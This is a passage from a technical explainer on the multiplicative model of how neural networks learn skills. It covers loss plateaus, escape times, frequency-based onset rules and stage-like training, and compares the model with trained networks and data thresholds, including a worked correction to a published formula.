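| 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.09 | 2.0 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.0033 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 0.005 | 0.08 |

Starting strength alone doesn't determine how long the plateau lasts. In the third row, R starts as small as before, but the plateau almost disappears because the large parameter gives the small one a steep gradient from the first step.

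The fourth row somewhat overstates the advantage of the unequal start. Because a² + b² also sets the curvature of the loss at the solution, a learning rate that is stable for equal parameters may be too large for unequal ones. Dividing the learning rate by the ratio of the final curvatures, about 4.6, moves the midpoint to 0.35, which is still much earlier than 2.3.

The two columns for a² + b² show the difference between the lazy and rich regimes. The sum a² + b² measures how strongly a training step on this skill changes the output. In the first row it grows a hundredfold during training, which is rich learning. In the last row it hardly changes, so the equation for R is almost linear.

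### Starts of opposite sign

Random initialization often gives a and b opposite signs, so their product starts negative while the target is positive. Early in training, when R is small compared with S, da/dT ≈ ηpS·b and db/dT ≈ ηpS·a. Adding and subtracting these equations shows that a + b grows exponentially at the rate ηpS, while a − b shrinks at the same rate. The product equals ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, so it becomes positive only once a + b exceeds a − b in magnitude.

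If a starts at 0.1 and b at −0.09, again with S = ηp = 1, then a + b is initially only 0.01 and a − b is 0.19. R starts at −0.009 and climbs to zero at about T = 1.5, when b changes from negative to positive. It reaches its midpoint at T = 5.3, more than twice as late as when both parameters start at 0.1.

If b is exactly −a, the sum a + b stays at zero, so both parameters decay towards the origin and the skill never appears. Any small disturbance moves the sum away from zero, so this exact case matters little in practice, but starting close to it gives a long plateau. Saxe and colleagues show that both parameters end training with the same sign as a + b, and that their product is S whether that sign is positive or negative.

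A network usually has many hidden units that can contribute to the same skill. In their position paper, Nam and colleagues study a model whose output is a sum of many products, divided by a normalising constant. Every parameter starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability, so about half the products have the right sign. In one case, the output starts at zero and the target is very small. In another, the number of products is very large and the normalising constant is its square root, so the starting output is typically about as large as the target. Neither case has a plateau, because the individual parameters are not small. Training is lazy, since the parameters need only tiny adjustments to fit the target.

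With a larger target or smaller starting weights, feedback makes products with the right sign grow and speed up, while those with the wrong sign shrink and slow down. A few hidden units can then produce most of the output. An initial output near zero is therefore a poor guide to the length of the plateau unless the parameters that produce it are also small.

### Which layer should start larger

Swapping a and b changes nothing for a single skill, but the layers of a network play different roles, so it matters which one starts larger. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved the smallest model that shows this, a linear network with many inputs and one hidden unit. Its first layer is a vector of weights, which has to turn towards the right direction to fit the target, and its second layer is a single number. The conserved difference also includes the layers' learning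 rates, so setting them to different values can create an imbalance too.

If the second layer starts much larger than the first, the first layer receives large gradients and turns quickly. Kunin and colleagues call this an upstream start, and in their linear model it gives lazy learning with no plateau. In a downstream start, the first layer is much larger. The second layer soon fits the data as well as it can with the first layer's initial direction, which is usually a poor one. The first layer must then turn, but its gradients include the small second-layer weight as a factor, so it turns slowly. A larger imbalance makes this take longer. An imbalance that would remove the plateau for a single skill can therefore create one when the network also has a direction to learn.

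Kunin and colleagues found that linear networks learn features quickly only from balanced starts. But in networks with ReLU-like units, an upstream start can rapidly change which inputs activate each hidden unit early in training, even though the weights move little. The network's internal features then change substantially without a long plateau. In a two-layer ReLU network trained to imitate a smaller one, upstream starts at a small overall scale gave the lowest error on new data.

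In their experiments on other networks, they mostly shrank the first layer's starting weights relative to the rest. With this change, a network needed fewer examples on a synthetic task with hierarchical structure. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, shrinking the embedding, which holds less than 6% of the parameters, considerably shortened the delay before the network could solve new examples. The exact theory covers only shallow networks trained by gradient flow, so the evidence for deeper networks is experimental. Random batches and finite steps break the conservation laws that the theory relies on.

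### Escape times for random and nonlinear networks

The power law for L equal parameters assumes an idealised start, but two papers from 2026 recover the same pattern under weaker assumptions. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks*, analysed deep linear networks with one output and independent random starting weights of scale s. They proved that the time to leave the neighbourhood of zero is roughly constant for one layer, proportional to log(1/s) for two, and proportional to s^−(L−2) for three or more. Random directions and slightly unequal layers change the constants but not how the time depends on s.

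More layers can make the loss fall faster after the escape. Watanabe and colleagues study tasks with many components of different sizes, on which the loss falls as a power of the time since the escape. They call a task difficult if it has large target weights along input directions that vary little. On one such task, the predicted power is 0.40 for one layer, 0.57 for two and 0.73 for four. On difficult tasks, the network's overall weights keep growing as it learns, which speeds up learning of the remaining components, and this effect is stronger with more layers. On easy tasks, the overall weights stop growing and depth does not change the power. The multiplicative model lacks this benefit because each skill has its own parameters, so learning one skill cannot enlarge the factors of another.

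Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extend the escape times to networks with smooth nonlinear units, including tanh and two types common in language models, GELU and SiLU. They also combine depth with imbalance. In their setting the first r layers start at a small scale ε and the remaining layers at ordinary size. The escape time is then

- roughly constant for r = 1
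- proportional to log(1/ε) for r = 2
- proportional to ε^−(r−2) for r of 3 or more

The number of layers that start small, rather than total depth, determines how the delay scales. A twenty-layer network with two small layers has a logarithmic delay, because the other eighteen transmit the signal at full strength and affect only the constant. The single-skill equations give the same result if r parameters start small and the rest are held at ordinary values, since only the small ones contribute to the power in the early growth.

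Rawal and DeWeese checked the formula for r from 1 to 6. For each r they fitted one constant at the smallest starting scale and then predicted the escape times at the other scales. The predictions agreed closely with simulated networks over 12 random starts. This tests the delay's dependence on ε well, but the theory does not predict the constant, which is needed to forecast the escape time of a new network.

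The escape time is also inversely proportional to the strength of the linear correlation between inputs and target, which corresponds to pS in the multiplicative model. If the target has several components, their correlations add as vectors and can partly cancel. The sum might therefore have a long plateau even if each component is easy to learn alone.

The theorem holds only if this correlation is above zero. In sparse parity it is zero, because no single bit carries information about the parity of three bits. The formula therefore gives no escape time for an ordinary network that learns parity from raw bits and must first find the relevant ones. The multiplicative model avoids this problem because its parity functions are built in.

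## Many skills with different frequencies

When the training data involve many skills, each skill in the multiplicative model still follows its own logistic curve, with its frequency p_k replacing p.

### Why the skills do not affect each other

Subtracting the model's output from the correct answer gives the error on an input x:

(S − R_1)·g_1(x) + (S − R_2)·g_2(x) + …

Squaring this gives one term per skill, such as (S − R_1)²·g_1², and one cross term for each pair of skills, such as 2(S − R_1)(S − R_2)·g_1·g_2. Two skills can influence each other only through a cross term. In multitask sparse parity, only one skill function is nonzero on any input, so every cross term vanishes. On the inputs of skill k, g_k² equals 1. Averaging over the data leaves

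L = ½ · [p_1(S − R_1)² + p_2(S − R_2)² + …]

No two terms share a parameter, so the derivation for one skill applies to each term separately, and the result is

R_k/S = 1/(1 + e^(c − 2ηp_kST))

If some inputs did exercise two skills, the equations would no longer separate. Let q be the average of g_1·g_2 over the data. Skill 1 would then grow according to

dR_1/dT = 2ηR_1 · [p_1(S − R_1) + q(S − R_2)]

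With a positive q, skill 1 would be learned faster early on, because raising R_1 would also reduce some of the error due to skill 2. This effect would disappear once skill 2 was complete. Each skill's timing would depend on the other's progress, and the pair of equations has no simple general solution.

In Nam and colleagues' model, the skills never share an input, so the separation is exact for any training set. For a finite set, the only change is that the actual share of examples belonging to skill k replaces p_k. Uncorrelated skill functions would not be enough to guarantee this. Two different parities of the same random bits agree on exactly half of all possible strings, so q is zero over the full set of inputs, but in a finite training set they would agree slightly more or less than half the time, which leaves a small cross term.

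### Onset times and rank

Time enters the formula for R_k only through the product p_k·T. If one skill is half as frequent as another and both start at the same strength, it takes exactly twice as long to reach 5%, 50% or any other fraction of the target. Because p_k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), it follows that

onset time of skill k = k^(α+1) · onset time of skill 1

Michaud and colleagues had already assumed in the quantization model that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k. In the multiplicative model, this rule follows from gradient flow.

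The table applies the rule to five skills with α = 0.6. Every skill starts at a millionth of its target strength, so c = 13.8. The unit of time is 1/(ηS). The figures were calculated from Nam and colleagues' formulas, not taken from their experiments.

| Skill k | Frequency p_k | Time relative to skill 1 | Onset (5%) | Midpoint | 95% | Strength of next skill at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
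| 1 | 59.3% | 1 | 9.2 | 11.7 | 14.1 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 19.6% | 3.0 | 27.8 | 35.3 | 42.9 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 5.8 | 53.2 | 67.6 | 82.0 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 9.2 | 84.3 | 107 | 130 | 11% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 13.1 | 120 | 153 | 186 | – |

The fifth skill takes about 13 times as long to learn as the first, and its rise from 5% to 95% is longer by the same factor, taking 65 units of time instead of 5. The later curves therefore look less abrupt on an ordinary time axis. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so multiplying all times by 13 only moves a curve sideways. All five curves have the same shape on this axis, and skill k lies (α+1)·log k to the right of the first.

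Adding rarer skills to the data delays the existing ones without changing their relative timing. With an endless list of skills and the same α, the most frequent skill would make up 44% of the data instead of 59%. Each of the first five skills would then take about a third longer to learn, and the fifth would still take 13 times as long as the first.

Unequal starting strengths disturb the rule only slightly, because the time to learn a skill depends logarithmically on its starting strength. The fifth skill would have to start more than 60 times as strong as the fourth to reach its midpoint first. Differences in difficulty can matter more. In multitask sparse parity, every skill is a parity of the same number of bits, so frequency is the only systematic difference between skills. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) found that a network may learn a frequent but complex task after a rarer,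 simpler one.

### Stage-like training

Nam and colleagues call training stage-like if the model finishes learning one skill before it starts on the next. They define this precisely with a small threshold, 5% in their illustration. Skill k must rise from 5% to 95% in less time than the gap between its onset and that of skill k+1.

Both times follow from the logistic formula. Let ℓ = ln(1/0.05 − 1) = ln 19, or about 2.94. Skill k has its onset at (c − ℓ)/(2ηp_kS) and then takes 2ℓ/(2ηp_kS) to reach 95%. The next onset comes later by a factor of (1 + 1/k)^(α+1). The factor 2ηp_kS cancels, which leaves the condition

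2ℓ < (c − ℓ) · ((1 + 1/k)^(α+1) − 1)

An equivalent form is easier to interpret:

p_k / p_(k+1) > (c + ℓ)/(c − ℓ)

The left side is the ratio between the frequencies of neighbouring skills. The right side is the ratio between the time at which a skill reaches 95% and its onset time, and this ratio is the same for every skill. A smaller starting value makes c larger and brings the right side closer to 1. The learning rate has no effect because it speeds up all skills by the same factor.

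For a starting value of 10⁻⁶, the right side is 1.54. With α = 0.6, the frequency ratios for k = 1 to 4 are 3.03, 1.91, 1.58 and 1.43, so the condition holds up to k = 3, where it is only just met, and fails from k = 4 onwards. This result is also calculated from the paper's formulas. The last column of the table shows that the second skill has barely begun to rise when the first reaches 95%, but the fifth is already at 11% when the fourth reaches 95%.

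The overlap grows quickly further down the list, because neighbouring skills become almost equally frequent. When the tenth skill reaches 95%, the eleventh is at 64%. By the time the hundredth reaches 95%, about 30 rarer skills have passed their onset and are still growing. A steeper power law does little to prevent this, since with α = 1 the condition holds for only one more value of k.

Nam and colleagues' claim that a sufficiently small start produces stage-like training holds for any given pair of neighbouring skills, but no single start is small enough for every pair in an endless list. With α = 0.6, separating the fourth skill from the fifth requires a starting strength below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of the target. The limit falls to about 10⁻¹⁷ for the tenth and eleventh skills, and to about 10⁻¹⁶¹ for the hundredth and 101st.

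Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, proved a general result of this kind for quantities that have different targets instead of different frequencies. They called learning incremental if one quantity nearly converges before another changes much. Let r be the ratio of the larger target to the smaller. When each quantity is a product of two parameters, the largest initial value that gives incremental learning shrinks exponentially in 1/(r − 1) as r approaches 1. With three or more parameters, it shrinks only as a power of r − 1. They concluded that incremental learning is possible in two-factor models but hard to see in practice.

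A small starting strength lengthens the plateau, relative to the rise, far more with three parameters than with two, so with three, even a small difference in frequency is enough to separate two skills. If each skill were a product of three parameters that all started at 0.01, with S = 1, its starting strength would again be 10⁻⁶, but the 5% condition would hold for roughly the first 50 skills instead of the first three.

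The multiplicative model's solution holds whether or not training is stage-like, because its skills are separate even when their curves overlap. Stage-like training matters for the comparison with ordinary networks, where skills share parameters and can interact. Nam and colleagues speculate that these networks still behave like the model because they learn different skills at different times, which leaves little chance for interaction. Their main experiments use only five skills, whose curves overlap little. The argument is weaker for long lists of rare skills, because many skills with similar frequencies would be learned at the same time.

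### Skills that share inputs and parameters

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that skills can separate approximately even when they are not built into the network. The target is a weighted sum of many functions. Each function depends on the input along a different direction, and these directions are orthogonal. Every function contributes to the target on every input. The network has one hidden layer, and training may pull the same hidden unit toward several directions, so the skills could interfere.

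They showed that each direction is still learned at its own time. Once the network has fitted one function, that function disappears from the error and stops affecting the other hidden units. If the weight of the p-th function is proportional to p^(−β), the time to learn it grows roughly as p^β. The network makes almost no progress on a direction until shortly before that time, then learns it quickly compared with the wait. The order depends partly on chance, because a direction tends to be learned sooner if some hidden unit happens to start closer to it.

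The proof assumes that the inputs are random Gaussian vectors with many more dimensions than there are functions to learn, and that the starting weights are tiny. The functions must also be of a type that gives gradient descent very little signal until a hidden unit points in roughly the right direction. This last condition produces long plateaus, which help keep the directions apart.

Separation also depends on the training algorithm. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent sparse parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times predicted by the 1/p rule. The network began to improve rapidly on the rarer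 task just after it had learned the more frequent one, a pattern they call the Domino effect.

To find the cause, Liu and colleagues built a simpler model in which each skill corresponds to a direction in a shared space of 1,000 parameters. The directions were at right angles, and the loss had a separate term for each skill. With ordinary gradient descent, the second skill's learning time was roughly inversely proportional to its frequency. They then tried sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. The frequent skill had the larger gradient, so it determined nearly all the signs until the network had learned it. The second skill then determined them, and as it was made rarer, its total learning time levelled off at twice the first skill's. Adam's behaviour was between that of the two methods.

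Separate loss terms therefore do not make skills independent under every algorithm. In the multiplicative model, sign gradient descent would have a different effect, because each parameter belongs to only one skill. With exact gradients and equal starting values, all parameters would grow at the same speed, so all skills would appear together regardless of frequency. The k^(α+1) rule is a prediction about ordinary gradient descent. Nam and colleagues used that method, with random batches, for most of their experiments. Michaud and colleagues used Adam and measured learning times proportional to p_k^(−0.81) instead of p_k^(−1).

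### The summed loss

With many skills, the total loss falls smoothly, at a rate that depends on α. By time T, the model has learned roughly those skills whose frequency exceeds some multiple of 1/T, so the number learned grows as T^(1/(α+1)). The remaining loss is proportional to the share of the data that uses skills not yet learned, which falls as the number learned to the power −α. The loss therefore falls as T^(−α/(α+1)). Nam and colleagues derive the same exponent for the number of training examples. Their exponent is −α for the number of parameters and −α/(α+2) for computation, which they define as training time multiplied by the number of parameters. Each exponent applies when the other resources are plentiful or, for computation, when it is divided optimally between time and parameters. With α = 0.6, the exponents are −0.375 for time and data, −0.6 for parameters and −0.23 for computation,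 so training ten times as long reduces the loss to about 42% of what it was. Their full derivation does not require training to proceed in stages, so the overlap among later skills leaves these exponents unchanged. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the power-law fall of the loss in language models from the times at which the models learned individual tokens. However, a power law in the total loss is weak evidence for this mechanism. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) identifies three mechanisms that produce curves of indistinguishable shape, and concludes that a learning curve alone is not enough to determine the internal structure of the system that produced it.

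## Predicted takeoff times against trained networks

Following each skill separately in a network that starts without any skill functions is a better test than the total loss. Nam and colleagues did this with multitask sparse parity. Their network had 37 inputs (5 control bits and 32 skill bits), one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units and a single output. The data contained five skills with α = 0.6. Each skill was the parity of three bits, and no two skills shared any of these bits.

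They used plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 and a target strength of 5. Each of the 30,000 training steps used 4,000 new examples, so the amount of data never limited learning. Even the rarest skill had about 180 examples in a typical batch. Every 50 steps, they estimated each skill's strength from 20,000 random inputs. They repeated the training at least ten times and plotted the results on the same graph as the model's predictions.

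### One fitted rate

Without adjustment, the multiplicative model predicts much faster learning than occurs in the trained network. With these settings, its formula predicts that the most frequent skill rises from 5% to 95% in about 20 steps. Unlike the model, the network has to find the three relevant bits among 32 and build the parity function from its hidden units.

To allow for this, Nam and colleagues multiply each skill function by a constant B between 0 and 1, so that the strength becomes R = B·ab. The constant enters the speed of R twice, once through the slopes for a and b and once through R itself:

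dR/dT = ηpB² · (a² + b²) · (S − R)

With a = b, the sum a² + b² equals 2ab, which is now 2R/B. One factor of B cancels, leaving

dR/dT = 2ηpB · R(S − R)

The constant therefore multiplies the rate of learning by B, but the paper prints B², which would be correct for a model with one parameter per skill, where nothing cancels. The slip does not affect the predictions, because Nam and colleagues fitted the number that multiplies the rate, and found 1/22, rather than calculating B from theory. It changes only the value of B, which is 1/22 rather than the square root of 1/22, about 0.21.

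They fitted this rate factor on a network trained on a single skill, then used it unchanged for all five skills:

R_k/S = 1/(1 + e^(c − 2ηp_kST/22))

With five skills, the predicted curve for skill k is thus the single-skill curve stretched in time by 1/p_k. The next table lists the stretch and the length of the rise for each skill, calculated from the formula and the published settings. For the single-skill network, the rise takes about 260 steps.

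| Skill | Frequency | Time relative to the single-skill network | Predicted rise from 5% to 95% (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 1.7 | 440 |
| 2 | 19.6% | 5.1 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 9.8 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 15.5 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 22.2 | 5,700 |

(The last stretch is close to 22 by coincidence.)

The onset times also depend on the starting strength, through the constant c. The paper gives the standard deviation of the starting weights as 0.001 in its text but 0.01 in its table of settings. In the model, making both parameters ten times smaller adds 4.6 to c, which delays the first skill by about 340 steps and the fifth by about 4,500. Anyone reproducing the onset times would need to know which value is right, though their ratios are the same for both.

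### Onsets that match and a finish that does not

In the trained networks, the five skills took off in the predicted order and at about the predicted times. The end of each rise was slower than predicted, so the skills took longer to reach full strength.

Nam and colleagues trace the slow finish to the hidden units. A network needs several units to express a parity function, and each unit's contribution grows at its own rate. They illustrate this with a network of three ReLU units that learns the parity of three bits from all eight possible inputs. Such a network normally has 16 parameters, but they tied the weights together so that only four are free. Call them u, v and w, one for each hidden unit, and d, a constant added to the output. If the bits are x₁, x₂ and x₃, and z = x₁ − x₂ + x₃, the output is

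−2u² · relu(−z) + v² · relu(1 − z) + w² · relu(z − 1) + d

where relu(q) equals q if q is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit's incoming and outgoing weights multiply each other, which is why u, v and w appear squared. The network computes the parity exactly when all three squares equal 2S and d equals −S:

| Inputs | z | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Constant | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
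| 010 | −1 | −4S | +4S | 0 | −S | −S |
| 000, 110, 011 | 0 | 0 | +2S | 0 | −S | +S |
| 100, 001, 111 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −S | −S |
| 101 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +2S | −S | +S |

At this solution the first unit supplies half the skill strength and the other two supply a quarter each. The three units grow at different speeds because they respond to different inputs and because each one changes the error that drives the others' growth. For example, the second unit has to raise the output on the three inputs in the second row, but this also raises it on 010, where the correct answer is −S. Its gradient is therefore weak at first and strengthens once the first unit starts to lower the output on 010.

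In the simulation, the first two units finished at about the same time and the third took about twice as long. Each unit's curve was close to a sigmoid, but their sum was not, and it departed from the multiplicative model's single logistic curve. Nam and colleagues used a rate factor of 1/3 for that logistic curve in this small network.

A simplified calculation shows why this hardly affects the onset. Suppose three quarters of a skill's strength follows a logistic curve with c = 10 and its midpoint at T = 1, and the remaining quarter follows the same curve at half the speed. The total reaches 5% at T = 0.74, compared with 0.71 without the slow part, but it reaches 95% at T = 2.28 instead of 1.29. Because the onset depends on the fastest units and the finish on the slowest, a model with one rate per skill can predict the onset correctly but get the finish wrong. The slow tail also makes training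 less stage-like than the formula implies, since one skill may still be finishing when the next takes off.

### The transformer test

Nam and colleagues also trained a small transformer with one block and four attention heads on five skills, with α = 0.9. They again used stochastic gradient descent, but added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They made five runs, each of which took two to three days on a graphics card.

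For α = 0.9, the k^(α+1) rule puts the second to fifth onsets at 3.7, 8.1, 13.9 and 21.3 times the first. The measured onset times followed this power law, and each skill's rise was roughly sigmoid. The frequency rule therefore holds in a second architecture, at least on this task. The comparison tests only the ratios between onset times, which need no fitted rate, so it does not show that the model can predict how many steps a transformer needs to learn a skill.

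### How demanding the test is

Correctly predicting the order in which a network learns the five skills is a weak achievement, because the skills differ only in frequency and almost any theory would predict that the more frequent ones are learned first.

The spacing is more informative, and five skills are enough to distinguish three possible rules. With α = 0.6, the 1/p rule puts the fifth onset 13.1 times as late as the first. The p^(−0.81) rule from the original experiments with Adam would make the ratio about 8. In the Domino model, the simplest model in Liu and colleagues' work on skill learning, a network learns skills strictly one after another and spends the same time on each, so the ratio would be 5.

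Comparing the absolute times also tests whether a skill learned alongside four others behaves like the same skill learned alone, only slower. The agreement suggests that it does, which was not guaranteed because all five skills share the same hidden units.

The onset times are much weaker evidence for the logistic formula. If a network learns each skill at a speed proportional to that skill's frequency, the ratios between onset times are the same whatever the shape of the learning curve. The formula therefore has to be tested against the shape of the rise, which it fits well at the start and poorly at the end.

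Equal difficulty also allows one rate factor to serve for all five skills, since each requires finding three relevant bits among 32. A parity of four bits would need its own factor. That factor cannot be derived from the model, so finding it would require first training a network on a skill of that difficulty.

Ren and colleagues' proof gives some theoretical support for a shared factor. The learning times in their network share a factor for the search, which grows with the number of input dimensions. The proof does not cover strings of bits, so it does not explain the value 1/22.

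### More skills, other optimizers and unequal difficulty

No one seems to have published a replication of the calibrated five-skill prediction. Several later experiments vary the conditions that Nam and colleagues held constant, and the frequency rule holds less precisely in most of them.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* has the closest test with more skills. A network with two hidden layers, trained with Adam, learned 64 skills, each the parity of two bits. Different skills could share a bit, and their frequencies were inversely proportional to rank. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network learned the skills exactly in order from most to least frequent. In four reruns, with either new starting weights or a new assignment of frequencies to skills, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77. In three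 of those reruns, one or two skills were still unlearned after 20,000 steps. The researchers attribute the scatter to differences between skills and to the features that skills share.

The same paper reports a second experiment, with 60 tasks arranged in a hierarchy. The answer to each task below the top level combined a new parity with the answer to the task above it. Learning time was proportional to p^(−0.98), very close to the 1/p rule. Adjusted for frequency, learning time rose by about 14% with each level down the hierarchy.

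*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) gives one reason why the 1/p rule can fail under Adam. It analyses the start of training in a linear model that predicts the next symbol. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by that gradient's typical size. If only a fraction p of the examples affect a parameter, its average gradient is proportional to p, but the random variation between batches is proportional to √p. When this variation dominates, Adam's average step is proportional to p/√p = √p. Learning time then grows as p^(−1/2), so a skill that is a hundred times rarer takes only ten times as long to learn. Parity networks need not behave like this linear model, but the exponent of −0.81 measured with Adam lies between −1/2 and −1.

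Liu and colleagues found a similar departure when they trained networks on 500 parity skills with several settings of Adam. The total loss fell as a power of training time, with an exponent that depended on the settings. For the settings that performed best, the exponent tended to lie between α/(α+1), which the 1/p rule implies, and α, which the Domino model implies.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports that takeoff time in two-layer transformers grew as a power of the sequence length and the input dimension. Replacing Adam with stochastic gradient descent delayed takeoff substantially and made it depend more strongly on task difficulty. A rate factor fitted under one optimizer is therefore unlikely to carry over to another.

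A rule based on frequency alone fails most clearly when skills build on one another. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks on four simple parities of 4 bits each and on a composite task, the parity of all 16 bits. All five tasks were equally frequent, yet the networks learned the simple ones first. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task, compared with 19 with one hidden layer. Most of the 27 learned it within 200 million examples.

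They then removed the simple tasks and trained only on the composite one. None of the 40 networks learned it within 2 billion examples. A likely explanation is that networks trained on all five tasks first compute the four simple parities and then combine them, which is far easier than finding a 16-bit parity directly. The multiplicative model instead predicts that the network should learn the composite skill five times as fast, because removing the other tasks raises its frequency from one fifth to 1.

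## How much data and how many parameters a skill needs

In the experiments on training time, neither data nor size limited the network's performance. Nam and colleagues then restricted each in turn. For data, they trained networks on a fixed set of examples for so long that time no longer mattered. For size, they varied the number of hidden units. The basic multiplicative model learns too easily to predict either result, so they extended it twice, adding one constant for data and another for hidden units.

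### Learning from a single example

If a training set of D examples contains d examples of a skill, the skill's share d/D replaces its frequency p in the logistic formula. R keeps its starting value if d is zero, but eventually reaches S if d is at least 1, however large the rest of the dataset is. Nam and colleagues therefore call the model a one-shot learner.

One example is enough to learn a skill because the skill function g is built into the model. The example only has to set the coefficient of g to S, and the output is then correct on all the skill's other inputs. With 32 skill bits, each skill has about 4.3 billion possible inputs.

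Learning a skill from one example takes a long time. The skill reaches half its target strength after cD/(2ηS) steps, which is proportional to the dataset size D. With a learning rate η of 0.05, a target strength S of 5 and c = 13.8, a skill that appears once among 1,000 examples reaches that point after 27,600 steps.

If training lasts long enough, whether a model learns a skill depends only on whether the skill appears in the data. A skill with frequency p appears at least once among D random examples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^D. In the five-skill task with α = 0.6, the rarest skill has a frequency of 4.5%, so 65 examples include it with 95% probability. With infinitely many skills, D examples cover roughly those with a frequency above 1/D. Training time sets a cutoff of the same form, so the loss falls with the same exponent in training time as in data.

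Nam and colleagues compare this to language models, which can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. They speculate that the built-in skill functions could represent some of what a language model gains from pretraining. The comparison is loose because a prompt doesn't change a language model's parameters, whereas the multiplicative model learns by changing a and b.

### Splitting a skill into components

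An ordinary network starts without g and has to construct it from examples. To imitate this, Nam and colleagues split each skill function into D_c component functions, e_1, e_2 and so on. The components are uncorrelated with one another, each has an average square of 1 on the skill's inputs, and their sum divided by √D_c equals g. The model's output on the skill is

a · (B_1·e_1 + B_2·e_2 + …)

with one parameter a for the whole skill and a separate parameter B for each component. Let w_1 = aB_1, w_2 = aB_2 and so on be the weights of the components. The skill is complete when every weight equals S/√D_c.

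Each training example gives one equation, because the weighted sum of the components at that input must equal the correct answer. So d examples give d equations for D_c unknown weights. If d is smaller than D_c, infinitely many sets of weights fit all the examples, and most of them give wrong answers on new inputs.

Gradient descent ends very near the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the solutions that fit the data. Each example x changes the weights B_1, B_2, … in proportion to e_1(x), e_2(x), …, so it can push them in only one direction. With d examples, the weights can move in at most d independent directions, and in all other directions they stay close to zero, where they started.

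The smallest case has two components. A skill bit that has no effect on the answer divides the skill's inputs into two halves. The function e_1 equals √2·g on the first half and 0 on the second, and e_2 is the reverse. These functions meet all the conditions. If the only training example lies in the first half, its equation gives w_1 = S/√2, the correct value. Because e_2 is zero at that example, w_2 stays close to zero. After training, the output is correct on the first half of the inputs and close to zero on the second.

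With more components, each example typically involves all of them, but the same principle applies. Once d reaches D_c, there are as many equations as unknowns. If the equations are independent, the correct weights are the only solution and the skill is complete.

Nam and colleagues' rule that D_c examples complete a skill also assumes that the equations are independent. The conditions above, which are the only ones they place on the components, don't guarantee this. In the two-component case, a second example could fall in the same half as the first and add nothing. If a skill consisted of 800 separate pieces of this kind, 800 random examples would cover only about 63% of them. The rule applies to components that are nonzero on most inputs, so that nearly every new example supplies a new equation.

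### The strength of a partly learned skill

For a skill with fewer than D_c examples, Nam and colleagues give this strength after training:

R/S = 1 − √(1 − d/D_c)

The two-component case shows that this formula is wrong. With one of the two examples needed, d/D_c = 0.5 and the formula gives R/S = 0.29. The correct value is 0.5, because R is the average of g times the output, and the output equals S·g on half the inputs and 0 on the other half.

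The error comes from the last step of their derivation. They first use a known result from linear regression to find the average loss on the skill:

L = (S²/2) · (1 − d/D_c)

This is correct. With d/D_c = 0.5 it gives S²/4, which is also the loss in the two-component case. They then convert the loss into a strength using L = ½(S − R)², a relation from the basic model, where the output is always R·g. An output of 0.29·S·g on every input would have a loss of S²/4, but the extended model's output is not proportional to g until the skill is complete. Part of its loss comes from other patterns in the output, which the conversion wrongly counts as missing strength.

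The first version of the paper has a relation that holds for any output f:

L = ½ · (S² − 2SR + average of f²)

For the minimum-norm solution, the average of f² equals SR. (Geometrically, the trained weights are the projection of the correct weights onto the directions that the examples supply, and a projection is at right angles to whatever it leaves out.) This simplifies the relation to L = ½S(S − R), and combining it with the average loss gives

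average of R/S = d/D_c

The strength therefore grows linearly on average. With hundreds of components, different training sets of the same size would give values within a few hundredths of each other.

| d/D_c | R/S, published formula | R/S, direct calculation | Remaining share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
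| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The latest version of the paper by Nam and colleagues (October 2024) contains the square-root formula, and the paper's public version history lists no erratum.

The correction changes the shape of the curve below the threshold. In the published formula, a skill's strength grows slowly at first and then ever faster until d reaches D_c. In the corrected version, it grows by the same amount with each example until it reaches the target, so the model predicts a steady rise with data rather than an abrupt one. Nam and colleagues use a logarithmic axis for their plots. A straight line also curves upwards on such an axis, so the two versions look more alike there than in the table.

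The correction leaves most of the other results unchanged. A skill still reaches full strength at D_c examples, and its strength still depends only on d/D_c, so the ratios between the thresholds of different skills are the same. The formula for the loss was already correct. The exponent that describes how the total loss falls doesn't depend on the correction either, because Nam and colleagues derive it from the basic one-shot model.

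### Five thresholds from one fitted number

For the data experiment, Nam and colleagues kept the network and optimizer from the training-time experiment, but in each run they drew every batch from one fixed training set. A run lasted 500,000 steps of 2,000 examples each, and the learning rate halved every 50,000 steps. With a training set of 17,700 examples, each example would appear more than 50,000 times. The researchers measured the skill strengths after training and repeated the experiment ten times.

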